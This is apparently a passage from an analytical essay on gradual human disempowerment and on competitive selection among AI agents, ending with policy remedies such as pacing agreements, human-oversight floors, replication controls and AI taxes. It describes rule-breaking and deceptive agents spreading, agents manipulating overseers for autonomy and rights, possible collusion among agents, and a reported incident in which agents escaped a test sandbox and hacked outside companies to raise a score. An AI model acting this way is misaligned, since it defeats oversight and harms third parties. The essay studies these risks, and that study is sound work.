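Hendrycks's account also overlaps with gradual disempowerment, because it includes several dangers that need no deceptive or power-seeking agent. He asks what would happen if developers succeeded in making AI systems as helpful as possible. People already depend on map apps to get around their own neighbourhoods, and in a 2021 survey he cites, two thirds of respondents couldn't spell "separate". People could lose effective control if AI makes the world more complicated while they become less capable. They could also lose it if the world changes so fast that firms and governments have to hand over more and more important decisions to keep up. In these scenarios, he writes, the AI systems "would only be doing what we told them to do".

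Only the point about speed involves competition. The rest could happen to the monopolist.

Losing a skill threatens human control when people would need it to check an AI's work or do without the AI, such as an engineer's ability to run a power grid by hand. Spelling and navigation are poor examples because someone who can't find the station without an app still decides where to go, and could learn the route in a week.

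Hendrycks makes the same argument about persuasion. An AI that wins over voters does what its campaign wants, but if every campaign has one, voters may stop agreeing on basic facts. As evidence that this has begun, he notes that the number of Americans who saw the opposing party as a threat to the nation's wellbeing doubled between 1994 and 2014. Facebook didn't exist for the first ten years of that period, so a good part of the increase must have other causes.

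AI companions are harder to classify. A lonely user gets what he asked for, but people who love their companions may resist switching them off even if they become dangerous. An agent that inspires affection therefore lasts longer than one that doesn't, without lying to anyone. This is selection among agents, and it spreads a trait that users want. Hendrycks thinks helpfulness in general spreads the same way, since selection favours the AI systems that are most useful in the short run, regardless of the later consequences.

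The two accounts may come closest to each other where selection makes agents more helpful and people lose influence because the help is so good. This scenario fits badly with the rest of Hendrycks's argument, which warns that selection will spread deception and the pursuit of power. It also suggests that removing every harmful trait from agents would still leave people vulnerable to gradual disempowerment.

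### How each makes the other worse

If people make fewer decisions, they also make fewer decisions about which AI agents to copy. People might hope to keep AI domesticated by noticing bad behaviour and selecting against it, but this is less likely to work as they leave more of the monitoring to AI.

This matters most inside AI companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, uses "handoff" to mean delegating all AI research and development to agents that a company runs internally, including safety assessments and the decision whether to deploy a model. Agents begin as assistants. As they become more numerous and capable, the tasks people still do become bottlenecks, and competition and better technology push the company to hand those over too. Pistillo and colleagues say handoff is progressing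 rapidly and will be complete when no human remains in the loop.

Companies might automate almost everything else but still have people decide whether to release a model. Approving a release takes little time compared with months of research, so it need not slow development much. But the people approving it would be relying on agents' reports. If those agents descend from models that earlier agents assessed, then earlier selection will also have shaped the reports.

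A change to the monopolist run shows how this could take people by surprise. Suppose the monopolist uses many agents and, when people make 30% of its decisions, its staff catch enough cheating that it copies rule-breakers 5% more slowly than honest agents. This handicap shrinks by half a point for each percentage point the human share falls, so it disappears when the share reaches 20%. At the monopolist's rate of delegation, this takes about eight years. After that, rule-breakers spread, though nobody has changed their design. Until then, managers would see honest agents steadily gaining ground in their records, and could reasonably conclude that their checks worked and that they could safely delegate more.

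Agents can also influence how much people delegate to them. Hendrycks expects power-seeking agents to manipulate their overseers into giving them more freedom, which lets more selfish behaviour spread, and the cycle repeats. He suggests that some agents may take on human traits that appeal to people's compassion, and governments might then grant them rights, such as a right not to be deactivated.

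The loop seems more likely to start with delegation. Even perfectly obedient agents can take over the checking just by being quicker and cheaper than humans, while manipulation can widen delegation only if some agents are already good at it. An economy could therefore go through years of gradual disempowerment with harmless agents and become vulnerable to competitive selection only afterwards.

The feedback can also lead firms to restore human control. If an agent is caught defrauding customers, its operator may put people back in charge of payments, and other firms may do the same before it happens to them. Aviation became safer partly because airlines learned from each other's failures. But such corrections depend on someone noticing the fraud and on enough people still knowing how to do the job, and delegation gradually makes both less likely.

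### One mechanism at two levels?

Competition appears in both accounts, so they could be read as describing a single mechanism. Firms select agents, markets select firms, and wars and trade select states. People lose at every level if whatever spreads fastest also depends on them least. Hendrycks encourages this reading when he presents automation as a sign that natural selection favours AI systems over humans, which makes people and machines rival variants competing for the same jobs. Kulveit and colleagues also describe selection acting on cultural ideas, both among individuals and among groups.

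The mathematics allows it. In 1972 Price extended his equation to populations within populations. Let *z* record whether an agent breaks rules and *w* how many copies it gets, and let *Z* and *W* be the averages of these in its firm. If no agent changes its own behaviour,

$$\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}\left(\frac{W}{\bar W},\, Z\right) + \mathrm{E}\left[\frac{W}{\bar W}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{firm}}\left(\frac{w}{W},\, z\right)\right]$$

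The covariance before the plus sign is selection among firms, and the rest is selection among the agents inside each firm.

Selection among firms and selection within them can change the share of rule-breaking agents in opposite directions. Suppose two firms start at the same size, and rule-breakers make up 20% of the agents in one and 60% in the other. Managers in both firms copy rule-breakers 10% faster than other agents because their results look better. But the firm with more rule-breakers pays more in fines and ends the year 10% smaller than the other. Selection among firms then lowers the overall share of rule-breakers by 1.1 percentage points, while selection within firms raises it by 1.9. The share therefore rises from 40% to 40.8%, though with heavy enough fines it would fall. So even if this is all one mechanism, knowing how selection affects firms doesn't tell us how it affects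 agents.

The single-mechanism view has more trouble explaining the monopolist, which hands over its decisions even though it has no rival. Saying that its managers "select" the convenient option over the tiresome one doesn't help, because every choice would then count as selection. The word would explain as little as "selfish" does when it is applied to a program that does a clerk's job.

The selection account also doesn't explain what happens to people after the automated firms have won. A state that no longer needs its citizens might ignore them or look after them generously, and selection favors one of these outcomes only if one kind of state outcompetes the other. MacInnes et al. give a reason why it might. Oman treated its people much better than Equatorial Guinea did, but Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to whether rulers feared a revolt rather than to competition between states.

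The two accounts appear to share a cause, competition, but describe different mechanisms. Competition can make bad AI agents more common, and it can also favor firms and states that don't rely on people. Either can happen without the other, and people can lose leverage even without competition.

The importance of the distinction depends on how strong competition is, which nobody has measured for AI. With a growth gap of 10%, firms that leave half their decisions to people fall from half the economy to about 8% of it in 25 years. With a gap of 1%, the same decline takes about 240 years. If the true figure is closer to 1%, most of the loss of human control would come from people handing over decisions for convenience, long before competition had much effect, and anyone who watched only for firms being driven out of business would miss it.

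## Would coordination between firms and states stop both?

Firms and states could try to weaken competition by agreeing to hold back together. Hendrycks gives a wartime example of why each side might go ahead anyway. Military leaders deciding how much autonomy to give their AI weapons see a 10% chance of losing control if they grant more, but they are certain to lose the war if they don't and the enemy does. He thinks rational leaders may take the risk, even though losing control could kill everyone on both sides.

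His example can be written as a simple game in which victory is worth 1 and defeat or loss of control is worth 0. If two evenly matched countries both hold back, each wins half the time and averages 0.5. If only one delegates, it wins unless it loses control, which has a 10% chance of happening, so it averages 0.9 and the other gets 0. If both delegate and share a single 10% risk, each wins half of the remaining 90% and averages 0.45.

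| What one country gets | Enemy holds back | Enemy delegates |
|---|---|---|
| If it holds back | 0.5 | 0 |
| If it delegates | 0.9 | 0.45 |

Each country does better by delegating, whatever the other does, so both delegate and each gets 0.45, though each would have got 0.5 if neither had delegated. A higher estimate of the risk may not change this. At 40%, delegating alone is still worth 0.6, which is more than 0.5, so both delegate and each gets 0.3.

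But the game treats losing control as no worse than defeat, even though countries often recover from lost wars and nobody recovers from extinction. If losing control is instead worth −10 and hits both countries whichever one causes it, delegating alone is worth −0.1, so a country does better to hold back as long as the other does. If the other delegates, holding back is worth −1 and delegating −0.55, because the country that holds back still faces the danger and also loses the war. This turns the dilemma into a problem of trust. Leaders who feared extinction enough would keep an agreement if they could check that the other country was keeping it, and break it otherwise.

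Leaders who see losing control as no worse than any other defeat would keep the agreement only if they also feared a penalty. Breaking the agreement gains them 0.4, so if inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty must exceed 0.8, nearly the value of winning the war. Hardly anyone could impose such a penalty during a war, which is a good reason to make the agreement in peacetime.

AI companies face a similar problem (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) explains that a company that waits gives its rivals time to win over customers, investors and the best researchers. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has let the company relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. Companies do sometimes hold back alone. OpenAI paused its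 largest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. But it released Astra even after testers said they couldn't tell whether the model was safe.

Companies compete repeatedly, unlike two countries fighting a single war, so if one breaks the agreement, the others can punish it later. With the game's payoffs, this is a weak deterrent. The company gains 0.4 once and then loses 0.05 in every later round, because everyone now delegates. It would take eight rounds to lose what it gained.

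### Coordination in the three-run model

Suppose firms do reach an agreement, and it cuts the yearly advantage of automated firms and of rule-breaking agents from 10% to 2%. The three runs then look like this after 25 years:

| Run | What changes | Start | Without the agreement | With the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | Human share of decisions | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Rule-breaker | Share of agents that break rules | 50% | 92% | 62% |
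| Monopolist | Human share of decisions | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The agreement slows both kinds of selection a great deal but doesn't stop either. In the obedient run, the human share still falls to 0.13, though it takes about 120 years instead of 25. If the agreement broke down, the decline would speed up again from the level it had reached.

The figure for rule-breaking agents is probably too hopeful. An agreement between firms makes it less costly for a firm to use more honest agents, but managers copy rule-breakers because their results look better, and this can happen even in a firm under no pressure. The agreement would have to cover how firms check their agents as well as how fast they automate.

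The agreement does nothing about the monopolist, whose managers delegate because it's convenient. Most real firms probably resemble the monopolist to some extent. If every firm in the obedient run also cut its human share by 5% a year for convenience, the average human share after 25 years would be 0.07 with the agreement and 0.04 without it, so people would have lost most of their decisions either way.

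Bostrom thought that stopping harmful evolution might require a single highest authority. Such complete coordination would end selection among states, but it would also give that authority a monopoly over the whole world. If it were funded by taxes on AI companies and had automated police, it would not need its people for anything, and they would have no other state to flee to or ask for help. Hendrycks warns that a repressive regime with advanced AI could watch the public so closely that its power became nearly impossible to undo. His warning concerns who sets an AI's objectives, but it applies equally to ending competition through a single world government. A democratic world government would be much better if voters could still control it once it no longer depended on them, but the gradual-disempowerment account gives reasons to doubt that they could.

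A cartel of firms is a less extreme case. Like the monopolist in the model by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, it would bear the whole loss when workers stopped spending. That would give it a reason to keep people employed, but only while it sold mainly to people rather than to other automated companies.

Coordination is safer if it limits particular dangerous actions and leaves many separate firms and governments in place, which is possible because rivals can agree on a few rules without merging.

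### Regulation, treaties and a coalition of AIs

Hendrycks wants governments to regulate AI the way the United States regulates aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration must approve a new design before it enters service, and the agency updates its rules after accidents. Deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95% in 20 years. He points out that aviation rules are "written in blood" and wants AI rules to come before the disasters. That is sensible but harder, because aviation regulators learned what to look for from crashes.

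Regulation is well suited to countering competitive selection among AI agents. If a regulator can recognise deceptive agents and refuses to license them, those agents lose their advantage in every firm it covers. Careful firms then don't have to trust careless ones to avoid deceptive agents, because the state enforces the same rule on both. The regulator can't enforce that rule on firms or armies abroad.

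Hendrycks looks to treaties to restrain competition between states. Governments that distrusted each other have still agreed to limit nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and he credits cooperation against proliferation with keeping several countries from getting nuclear weapons. These precedents are encouraging, but nuclear inspectors can look for large, distinctive things such as enrichment plants. It's much harder to check how much authority an army gives its software. A country could have officers approve every strike during an inspection, then remove that requirement an hour later.

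Hendrycks's most unusual proposal is a coalition of AIs that restrains any AI trying to seize power. He calls it an AI Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state. The idea comes from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who studied how people resist bullies. In a troop of capuchin monkeys, the strongest male eats first and mates with whichever females he likes. People often band together against anyone who tries to dominate them like this, and weapons let a weak person defeat a strong one. Hendrycks hopes that AI agents with different aims could band together in the same way, with people's help. He wants developers to build the technical means for this early, because security is hard to add to a system later, as it was with the internet.

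The coalition fails if one agent is stronger than all the others combined. It fails much worse if its members collude against people. Hendrycks still thinks a group of AIs with differing goals is plausibly less risky than a single powerful one.

His argument about kin selection makes that less reassuring. If copies of an agent tend to favour each other, a coalition is safest when its members come from many unrelated designs, but a few companies supply most of the strongest models. An incident in July 2026 also showed how closely agents can work together without being asked to. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the agents as a fanatically devoted collective whose members sacrificed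 themselves for the group. They all belonged to one company, so the incident is only weak evidence about collusion between agents from rival companies.

Hendrycks proposes guarding against collusion by keeping the AIs dependent on people. He compares this to corals, which shelter algae and receive as much as 90% of the organic material the algae make. People have little to offer advanced AIs in return, so developers would have to build the dependence in, perhaps by designing AIs that work properly only if people are doing well. He expects AIs to eventually evolve ways around this dependence, but recommends it for the short term.

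*Being Against Handoverism*, by the blogger thezvi, describes a similar, more recent plan from the computer scientist Boaz Barak. People would use aligned AIs to stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. Barak thinks this would require a limit on how fast AI improves, and he doesn't know a good way to set one. So even a coalition of AIs may not remove the need for people to agree on such a limit.

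The coalition also does nothing to restore human leverage. If it worked perfectly, it would give governments one more way to keep order without human soldiers or police.

### The attempts of 2026

On 28 July 2026, AI workers published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". By the next day, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including senior executives, had signed it, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories write that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which is almost exactly the collective-action problem in the game (the letter is reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development,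 but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

The letter appealed to a government partly because competition law may prevent companies from making a deal themselves. It generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce. In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws nevertheless urged the companies to work together until safety caught up, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Amodei wrote the same month that some useful kinds of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support.

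He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with employee-like access, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits, and that their governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the idea, but the two governments that could oversee such an arrangement did not. President Trump rejected it, saying that whoever wins AI wins, and China's side called it a "Cold War playbook".

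*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law for the United States. According to the summary in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the law would let regulators block the training, release or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next ones, except for safety work. An expert agency would set capability thresholds that no company could cross without matching improvements in safety, but Amodei's essay proposes no values for them. Choosing the values could be hard if, as the writer Nathan Lambert argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, nobody can measure the frontier.

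Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He considers the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls the essay a step in the right direction that doesn't go far enough. A delay at one company may postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks, because the other companies haven't stopped and one of them could reach those capabilities first.

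Outsiders can't easily check even this small step. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one, and that the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October listing documents. Because a false statement there would carry legal risk, Tech Trenches accepts that some date moved. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but this is poor evidence that investors expected the delay to cost little, because index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

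Amodei compares the September plan's embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that banks listen to supervisors because the state can punish banks that don't. The November proposal partly meets this objection by giving regulators power to block a model. The evaluators may still see less than the plan promised, since thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have held back some access to protect their intellectual property.

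### Does pacing serve the companies that ask for it?

Critics also accuse Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, or bending an industry's rules to suit the firms already in it. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused the company's co-founder Jack Clark of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti thought Clark and Amodei sincerely believed in the danger. Karpf accepts that Amodei is worried, but notes that he wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

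Even if its supporters are sincere, a rule can both reduce a real danger and protect the leading companies. Amodei's law would apply only to frontier companies, which spares small firms the cost of complying. But a company that caught up with the leaders would face thresholds set after the leaders were established. Two tests proposed by Fist, Khan and colleagues in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* would help. A policy shouldn't put more cautious companies at a disadvantage, and it shouldn't create powers that someone could misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

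The charge against pacing matters more for gradual disempowerment than critics probably intend. If pacing left two or three companies in permanent control of the best AI, weaker competition might make agents safer, but most people would depend on a few firms that didn't depend on them.

### Could the United States slow down alone?

Amodei thinks the right choices could make the risks very small. Lifland replies that this would take many years of slowing down, and that the US lead over China is far shorter. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

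Hendrycks assumes in his war example that whoever holds back alone is certain to lose. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives reasons to think this is wrong for the country in the lead. Chinese companies are about six or seven months behind, but they keep up partly by learning from American models. Without that help they would be 13 or 14 months behind. If American companies held back each new model for longer, Chinese companies would have less to learn from and might slow down too. The United States would lose more of its lead if it restricted computing power or automated research, but probably not all of it.

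In the original game, holding back is the better response to a rival that goes ahead if holding back is worth more than 0.45. A leader might reach that value by slowing down a little. But a lead of 13 or 14 months is far short of the many years Lifland wants, so ChinaTalk's argument supports a modest slowdown by one country and does little to weaken his case for an agreement.

Talks between the two governments have so far achieved much less than that. Around a Chinese state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation, which Amodei welcomes. A hotline can keep one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, and regular contact might build some trust, but the hotline doesn't limit what either country develops.

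Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, has made a far more ambitious proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China would jointly pause frontier research for a couple of years, with elaborate checks against cheating. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* says the plan reads a bit like a fairy tale because it needs world leaders to set aside politics and greed. The war game gives the plan a little more support. If both governments came to see losing control as much worse than losing the race, they could keep the agreement out of self-interest, as long as the checks worked.

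### What the proposals would slow down

Most of these measures target how quickly new capabilities are developed. Several would also affect which agents companies copy, but hardly any would affect how much leverage humans have.

| Measure | Speed of capabilities | Choice of agents | Human leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| July letter | Asks for the tools to slow it | No | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Only by checking other limits | Yes: outsiders may notice bad behaviour | Slightly: companies have to answer to a few more people |
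| Power to block models | Yes | Yes: unsafe models get fewer copies | No |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Yes | Yes: people can examine a model before it helps build its successor | Yes, for AI researchers |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Barely | Perhaps, if the safety work succeeds | No |
| US–China hotline | No | Slightly: each country may learn from the other's incidents | No |
| Plan A | Yes | Yes, if companies use the time for safety | Indirectly, by giving people time to protect it |

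Supporters of pacing often present its small effect on everyday use as a benefit. Rodriguez reassures her audience that businesses could keep finding new uses for today's models even if companies stopped building stronger ones. Fist and colleagues would ideally go further and speed up the spread of existing AI. That makes sense if the danger lies in the next model, but firms can already use existing models to replace their purchasing departments, and governments can use them to replace tax inspectors. Slowing frontier development while speeding up adoption could therefore make agents safer but also reduce people's leverage faster.

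Slowing the development of frontier models would still help indirectly. Stronger models could replace people in more jobs, so delaying them would keep some people necessary for longer. Amodei also argues that society needs time to decide how to use AI. Kulveit and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Extra time might allow people to develop one, but they would have to act on it while firms and governments still needed them.

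The July letter from AI workers carried weight partly because their employers couldn't easily replace 1,200 of them, including senior executives. Once AI can do most of the research, employers could ignore a similar letter much more easily. The proposed wait before a model can help build its successor would therefore protect some human leverage, though that leverage belongs to a small and unusually well-paid group.

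## What can be done by limiting delegation, aligning agents or controlling how they are copied?

Governments can change the results of competition without slowing it. They could reserve certain decisions for people, require agents to be more trustworthy, or control which agents anyone may copy. They could also let AI take over the work and try to restore some human influence in other ways, for example by taxing AI and sharing the money.

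### A legal floor on human decisions

Suppose a law requires people to make at least 20% of the decisions in every firm. In the obedient run, the more automated half of the firms would have to raise their human share from 10% to 20%. Even if those firms still grew 10% a year faster, the average human share after 25 years would be about 23% instead of 13%, and it could never fall below 20%. The monopolist would reach the legal minimum after about eight years and could not reduce its human share further.

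In the rule-breaker run, people already make 30% of the decisions, so the floor changes nothing unless those people catch agents breaking rules. Firms in that run copy rule-breakers 10% faster, so reviewers would have to find and withdraw about 9% of them a year to cancel the advantage. Over 25 years, the share of rule-breakers would fall from 50% to 16% if reviewers withdrew 15% a year, but rise to 75% if they withdrew only 5%.

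The best-known existing rule is much weaker than this floor. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, lending, education, policing and the courts. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, monitor them, spot anomalies, and stop or override them. But it doesn't set how many decisions people must make. Article 14 would allow a bank to let AI decide every loan application while one trained employee watched for problems.

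The rule doesn't apply yet, either. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but a few days before that date a law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed it. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. The rule will cover systems already in use by then only if their makers significantly change the design, though separate provisions apply to public authorities. An employer could therefore keep using an older hiring system for years without meeting the new requirements.

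The Omnibus also relaxed a duty that matters for oversight. Companies used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they only have to take measures to support that understanding. Other parts of the Act are already in force, including a ban on manipulative or deceptive techniques, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. That ban is relevant to the rule-breaker run because it makes one kind of cheating less profitable.

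Armies face even looser limits. In October 2026, 163 states voted at the United Nations for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The five that voted against were Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons*, 2026). Talks in Geneva the next month ended with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, though it may not be binding. The 128 countries in those talks decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a deal (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

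In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can easily check that the other is complying, but the promise is easy to keep because a government gains little by letting software start a nuclear war. An army would give up much more by promising to have a person approve every drone strike.

### Do reviewers exercise judgment?

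Requiring a minimum level of human decision-making does little good if people approve whatever the AI recommends. Researchers use the term "automation bias" for excessive reliance on a machine's output. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of this bias. That is a fairly modest requirement, since people can know about a bias and still have it. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people treat human oversight as "a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once someone is overseeing it.

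An experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, published in 2023, gives an idea of how strong the bias can be. They had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. In the main part of the test, 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

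These radiologists were trained and could see the evidence for themselves, and most reviewers of AI decisions will have less to base their judgments on. The experienced radiologists were better at resisting bad suggestions, but they had gained their experience by reading mammograms themselves, and delegation gives the next generation fewer chances to do that.

If an AI is right 99% of the time, a careful reviewer will approve about 99% of its decisions, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. A better test is to slip wrong recommendations into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. Airport security services test their screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens. A law could require reviewers to catch a minimum share of planted errors, which would be harder to fake than a signature.

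### Why such limits may not last

Kulveit and colleagues recommend mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI autonomy in some areas, and restrictions on AI systems owning assets. But they expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps. Each limit means forgoing some benefit, and the larger that benefit is, the more people gain by getting around the limit.

Suppose a lender decides 500,000 loan applications a year and the law requires people to decide a fifth of them. If reviewers are paid $40 an hour and spend 15 minutes on each application, the reviews cost $1 million a year. If they spend 30 seconds on each and accept the AI's answer, the reviews cost about $33,000. The lender's records look the same either way. As the AI improves, careful review will change fewer outcomes, so managers will find it harder to justify the extra $967,000.

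Countries have a similar problem. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to keep people in charge, the countries where people have the least power may end up with the strongest economies.

The delay to the AI Act provides some support for their argument. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, recounts that supporters of the delay spoke of simplification and protecting Europe's competitiveness. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* cites media reports that large American and European technology firms had lobbied for easier rules. But the official explanation is also plausible. The technical standards for complying with the Act were late, and so were the national authorities meant to enforce it. Lawmakers also set fixed new dates and added new bans. Raposo, who thinks the Act demands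 too much of high-risk systems, considers the changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels mainly bought time.

Expensive limits can last a long time, however. Airlines would save money with one pilot in the cockpit of a large passenger jet, but regulators still require two. Rich countries have kept their bans on child labour even though some employers would profit from it. These rules survive partly because pilots can strike and parents can vote. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that people will lose this kind of power, rules that protect human decisions will be easiest to repeal when people need them most. Governments would therefore do better to introduce them early and defend them while people can still use strikes and votes to resist repeal.

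### What obedient agents would fix

Operator alignment, or making agents reliably do what their operators want, would only partly help in the rule-breaker run. It would stop an agent that cheats suppliers without its owner's knowledge, but not one whose owner wants suppliers cheated. To stop the second kind, developers would have to build agents that refuse unlawful orders, or courts would have to penalize such orders heavily enough to deter owners from giving them.

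Operator alignment does not help in the obedient run, where every agent already does as it is told, or with the monopolist, whose managers choose to delegate. It may make things worse, since people delegate more readily to an agent they trust. If more reliable agents led the monopolist to cut the human share of decisions by 8% a year instead of 5%, people would make about 4% of its decisions after 25 years instead of 8%.

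Kulveit and colleagues therefore want research into what they call "ecosystem alignment", which would keep a whole society of people, institutions and AI systems serving human interests. They admit that nobody has a compelling vision of what such a society would look like, so for now the term describes a problem more than a remedy.

Aligned agents could also help people coordinate, which is a better reason to think that alignment would help with gradual disempowerment. Suppose 60 haulage firms would all prefer to keep human dispatchers if at least 50 of them did, but none wants to commit first. Each firm's agent could submit a conditional promise in private, and the agreement would take effect only once 50 had signed. The agents could then check each other's records for cheating. In the CoopEval experiments, enforced contracts brought AI players close to full cooperation, which suggests that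 agents can use such arrangements, at least in simple games.

Kulveit and colleagues recommend investing in tools for bargaining and forecasting, including conditional prediction markets. In such a market, people bet on what would happen if a government adopted a policy, and the bets are cancelled if it doesn't. A city could use one to estimate how many benefit claims it would wrongly refuse if it automated its appeals office.

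These tools work when people want the same outcome but can't trust each other to act on it. They could slow the decline in the obedient run if the firms' owners regretted it. They would help much less if the owners were happy to replace their workers, and they wouldn't help with the monopolist, which has nobody to coordinate with. Competition law might also forbid the hauliers' agreement.

### Control over copying

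In the abstract of their April article, reprinted by The Living Library, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose to restrict replication, treat model variants as genetic material and change which traits selection favours. The Brighter Side of News lists what this would involve. A person would have to give approval before an AI system could deploy itself or start running on machines of its own. Reviewers would check the origin of adapters and merged models before anyone used them. Developers would test routinely for deception so that deceptive variants were selected against.

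Rana and Singh propose more concrete rules. Developers of powerful agents would have to keep lineage records, which trace the ancestry of every prompt, memory, tool and adapter. Each variant would carry a revocable digital signature. The rules would forbid agents to rent cloud computers on their own or deploy themselves without supervision.

For example, a sales agent might note in its memory that customers order more when it hides delivery delays, and the firm, pleased with the agent's results, might copy that memory into 40 other agents. If an employee discovered the trick in one agent, lineage records would let her find the other 40 instead of correcting only that one. She could then cancel the signatures of all 41, and cloud companies that check signatures would stop running them.

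The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that the three scientists want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and "absolute and complete", because partial control favours the agents that escape it. If one agent escaped and the number of copies doubled every week, there would be about a million after 20 weeks, given enough computing power.

*Robot Evolution*, an earlier paper, suggested building new physical robots only in a central facility, which might give humans nearly complete control over how they are copied. The facility could limit the number built per day, test each robot before release and shut down production in an emergency. This could work for robots because they need a factory, but copying a program takes only a computer, so it would be harder to control this way.

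Complete control is almost impossible when anyone can download a model. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and cancelling the model's digital signature does not stop it from running on a computer that never checks signatures.

Governments could ban the open release of very capable models or make cloud companies check what they run. Such checks would catch models that need a data centre but miss those that run on a desktop computer. A ban on releasing agents built to replicate themselves, which Boudry also supports, would not affect most open models. But someone could download a permitted model and add the ability to replicate.

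Central control would also concentrate political power, because an office that had to approve every copy of every AI system would decide what AI everyone else could have. If that office answered to voters who had lost their leverage, it would add to gradual disempowerment. Even a perfect system of control would affect only the rule-breaker run. Hammer Co. could still replace its purchasing manager with a fully licensed agent copied only from approved agents.

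### Choosing what selection rewards

Harris proposes replacing human judges with automated tests. A company could combine this with two conditions from his model, a ceiling on fitness and locked copies of earlier versions. It would award computing power by an automatic score, cap how much any version could receive, and keep a locked copy of every approved agent.

Fitness would then settle at its highest reachable value. Harris proves that average usefulness would settle at the value corresponding to that fitness, as long as usefulness is bounded and varies smoothly with fitness. This helps only if the fittest programs are useful. Even then, a high average can coexist with rare dangerous programs. If one program in a million is dangerous and ten million are running, about ten of them are dangerous.

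Loopholes in an automated test can defeat its purpose. In a well-known case, an AI trained to score points in a boat-racing game went round in circles hitting the same three targets and never finished the race. The simulated market of Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues is a further warning. Its rule charged for each token and could not be influenced by flattery, but selection still ruined the agents' accuracy.

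Harris's proposal also conflicts with limiting delegation. It reduces what agents can gain from deception by no longer having people judge AI, which is one of the tasks people most need to keep. People could keep some control by writing the tests, changing them when agents find loopholes and investigating a random sample of agents themselves, but agents could try to mislead them during those investigations.

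### Taxing AI

Taxes and redistribution start from the assumption that AI will replace a lot of human work. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, worry first about government revenue. They use a formula from Korinek and Lockwood for the most a government can raise from taxes on labour:

$$\max \frac{\text{labour tax revenue}}{\text{GDP}} = \frac{1-\alpha}{1+\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}$$

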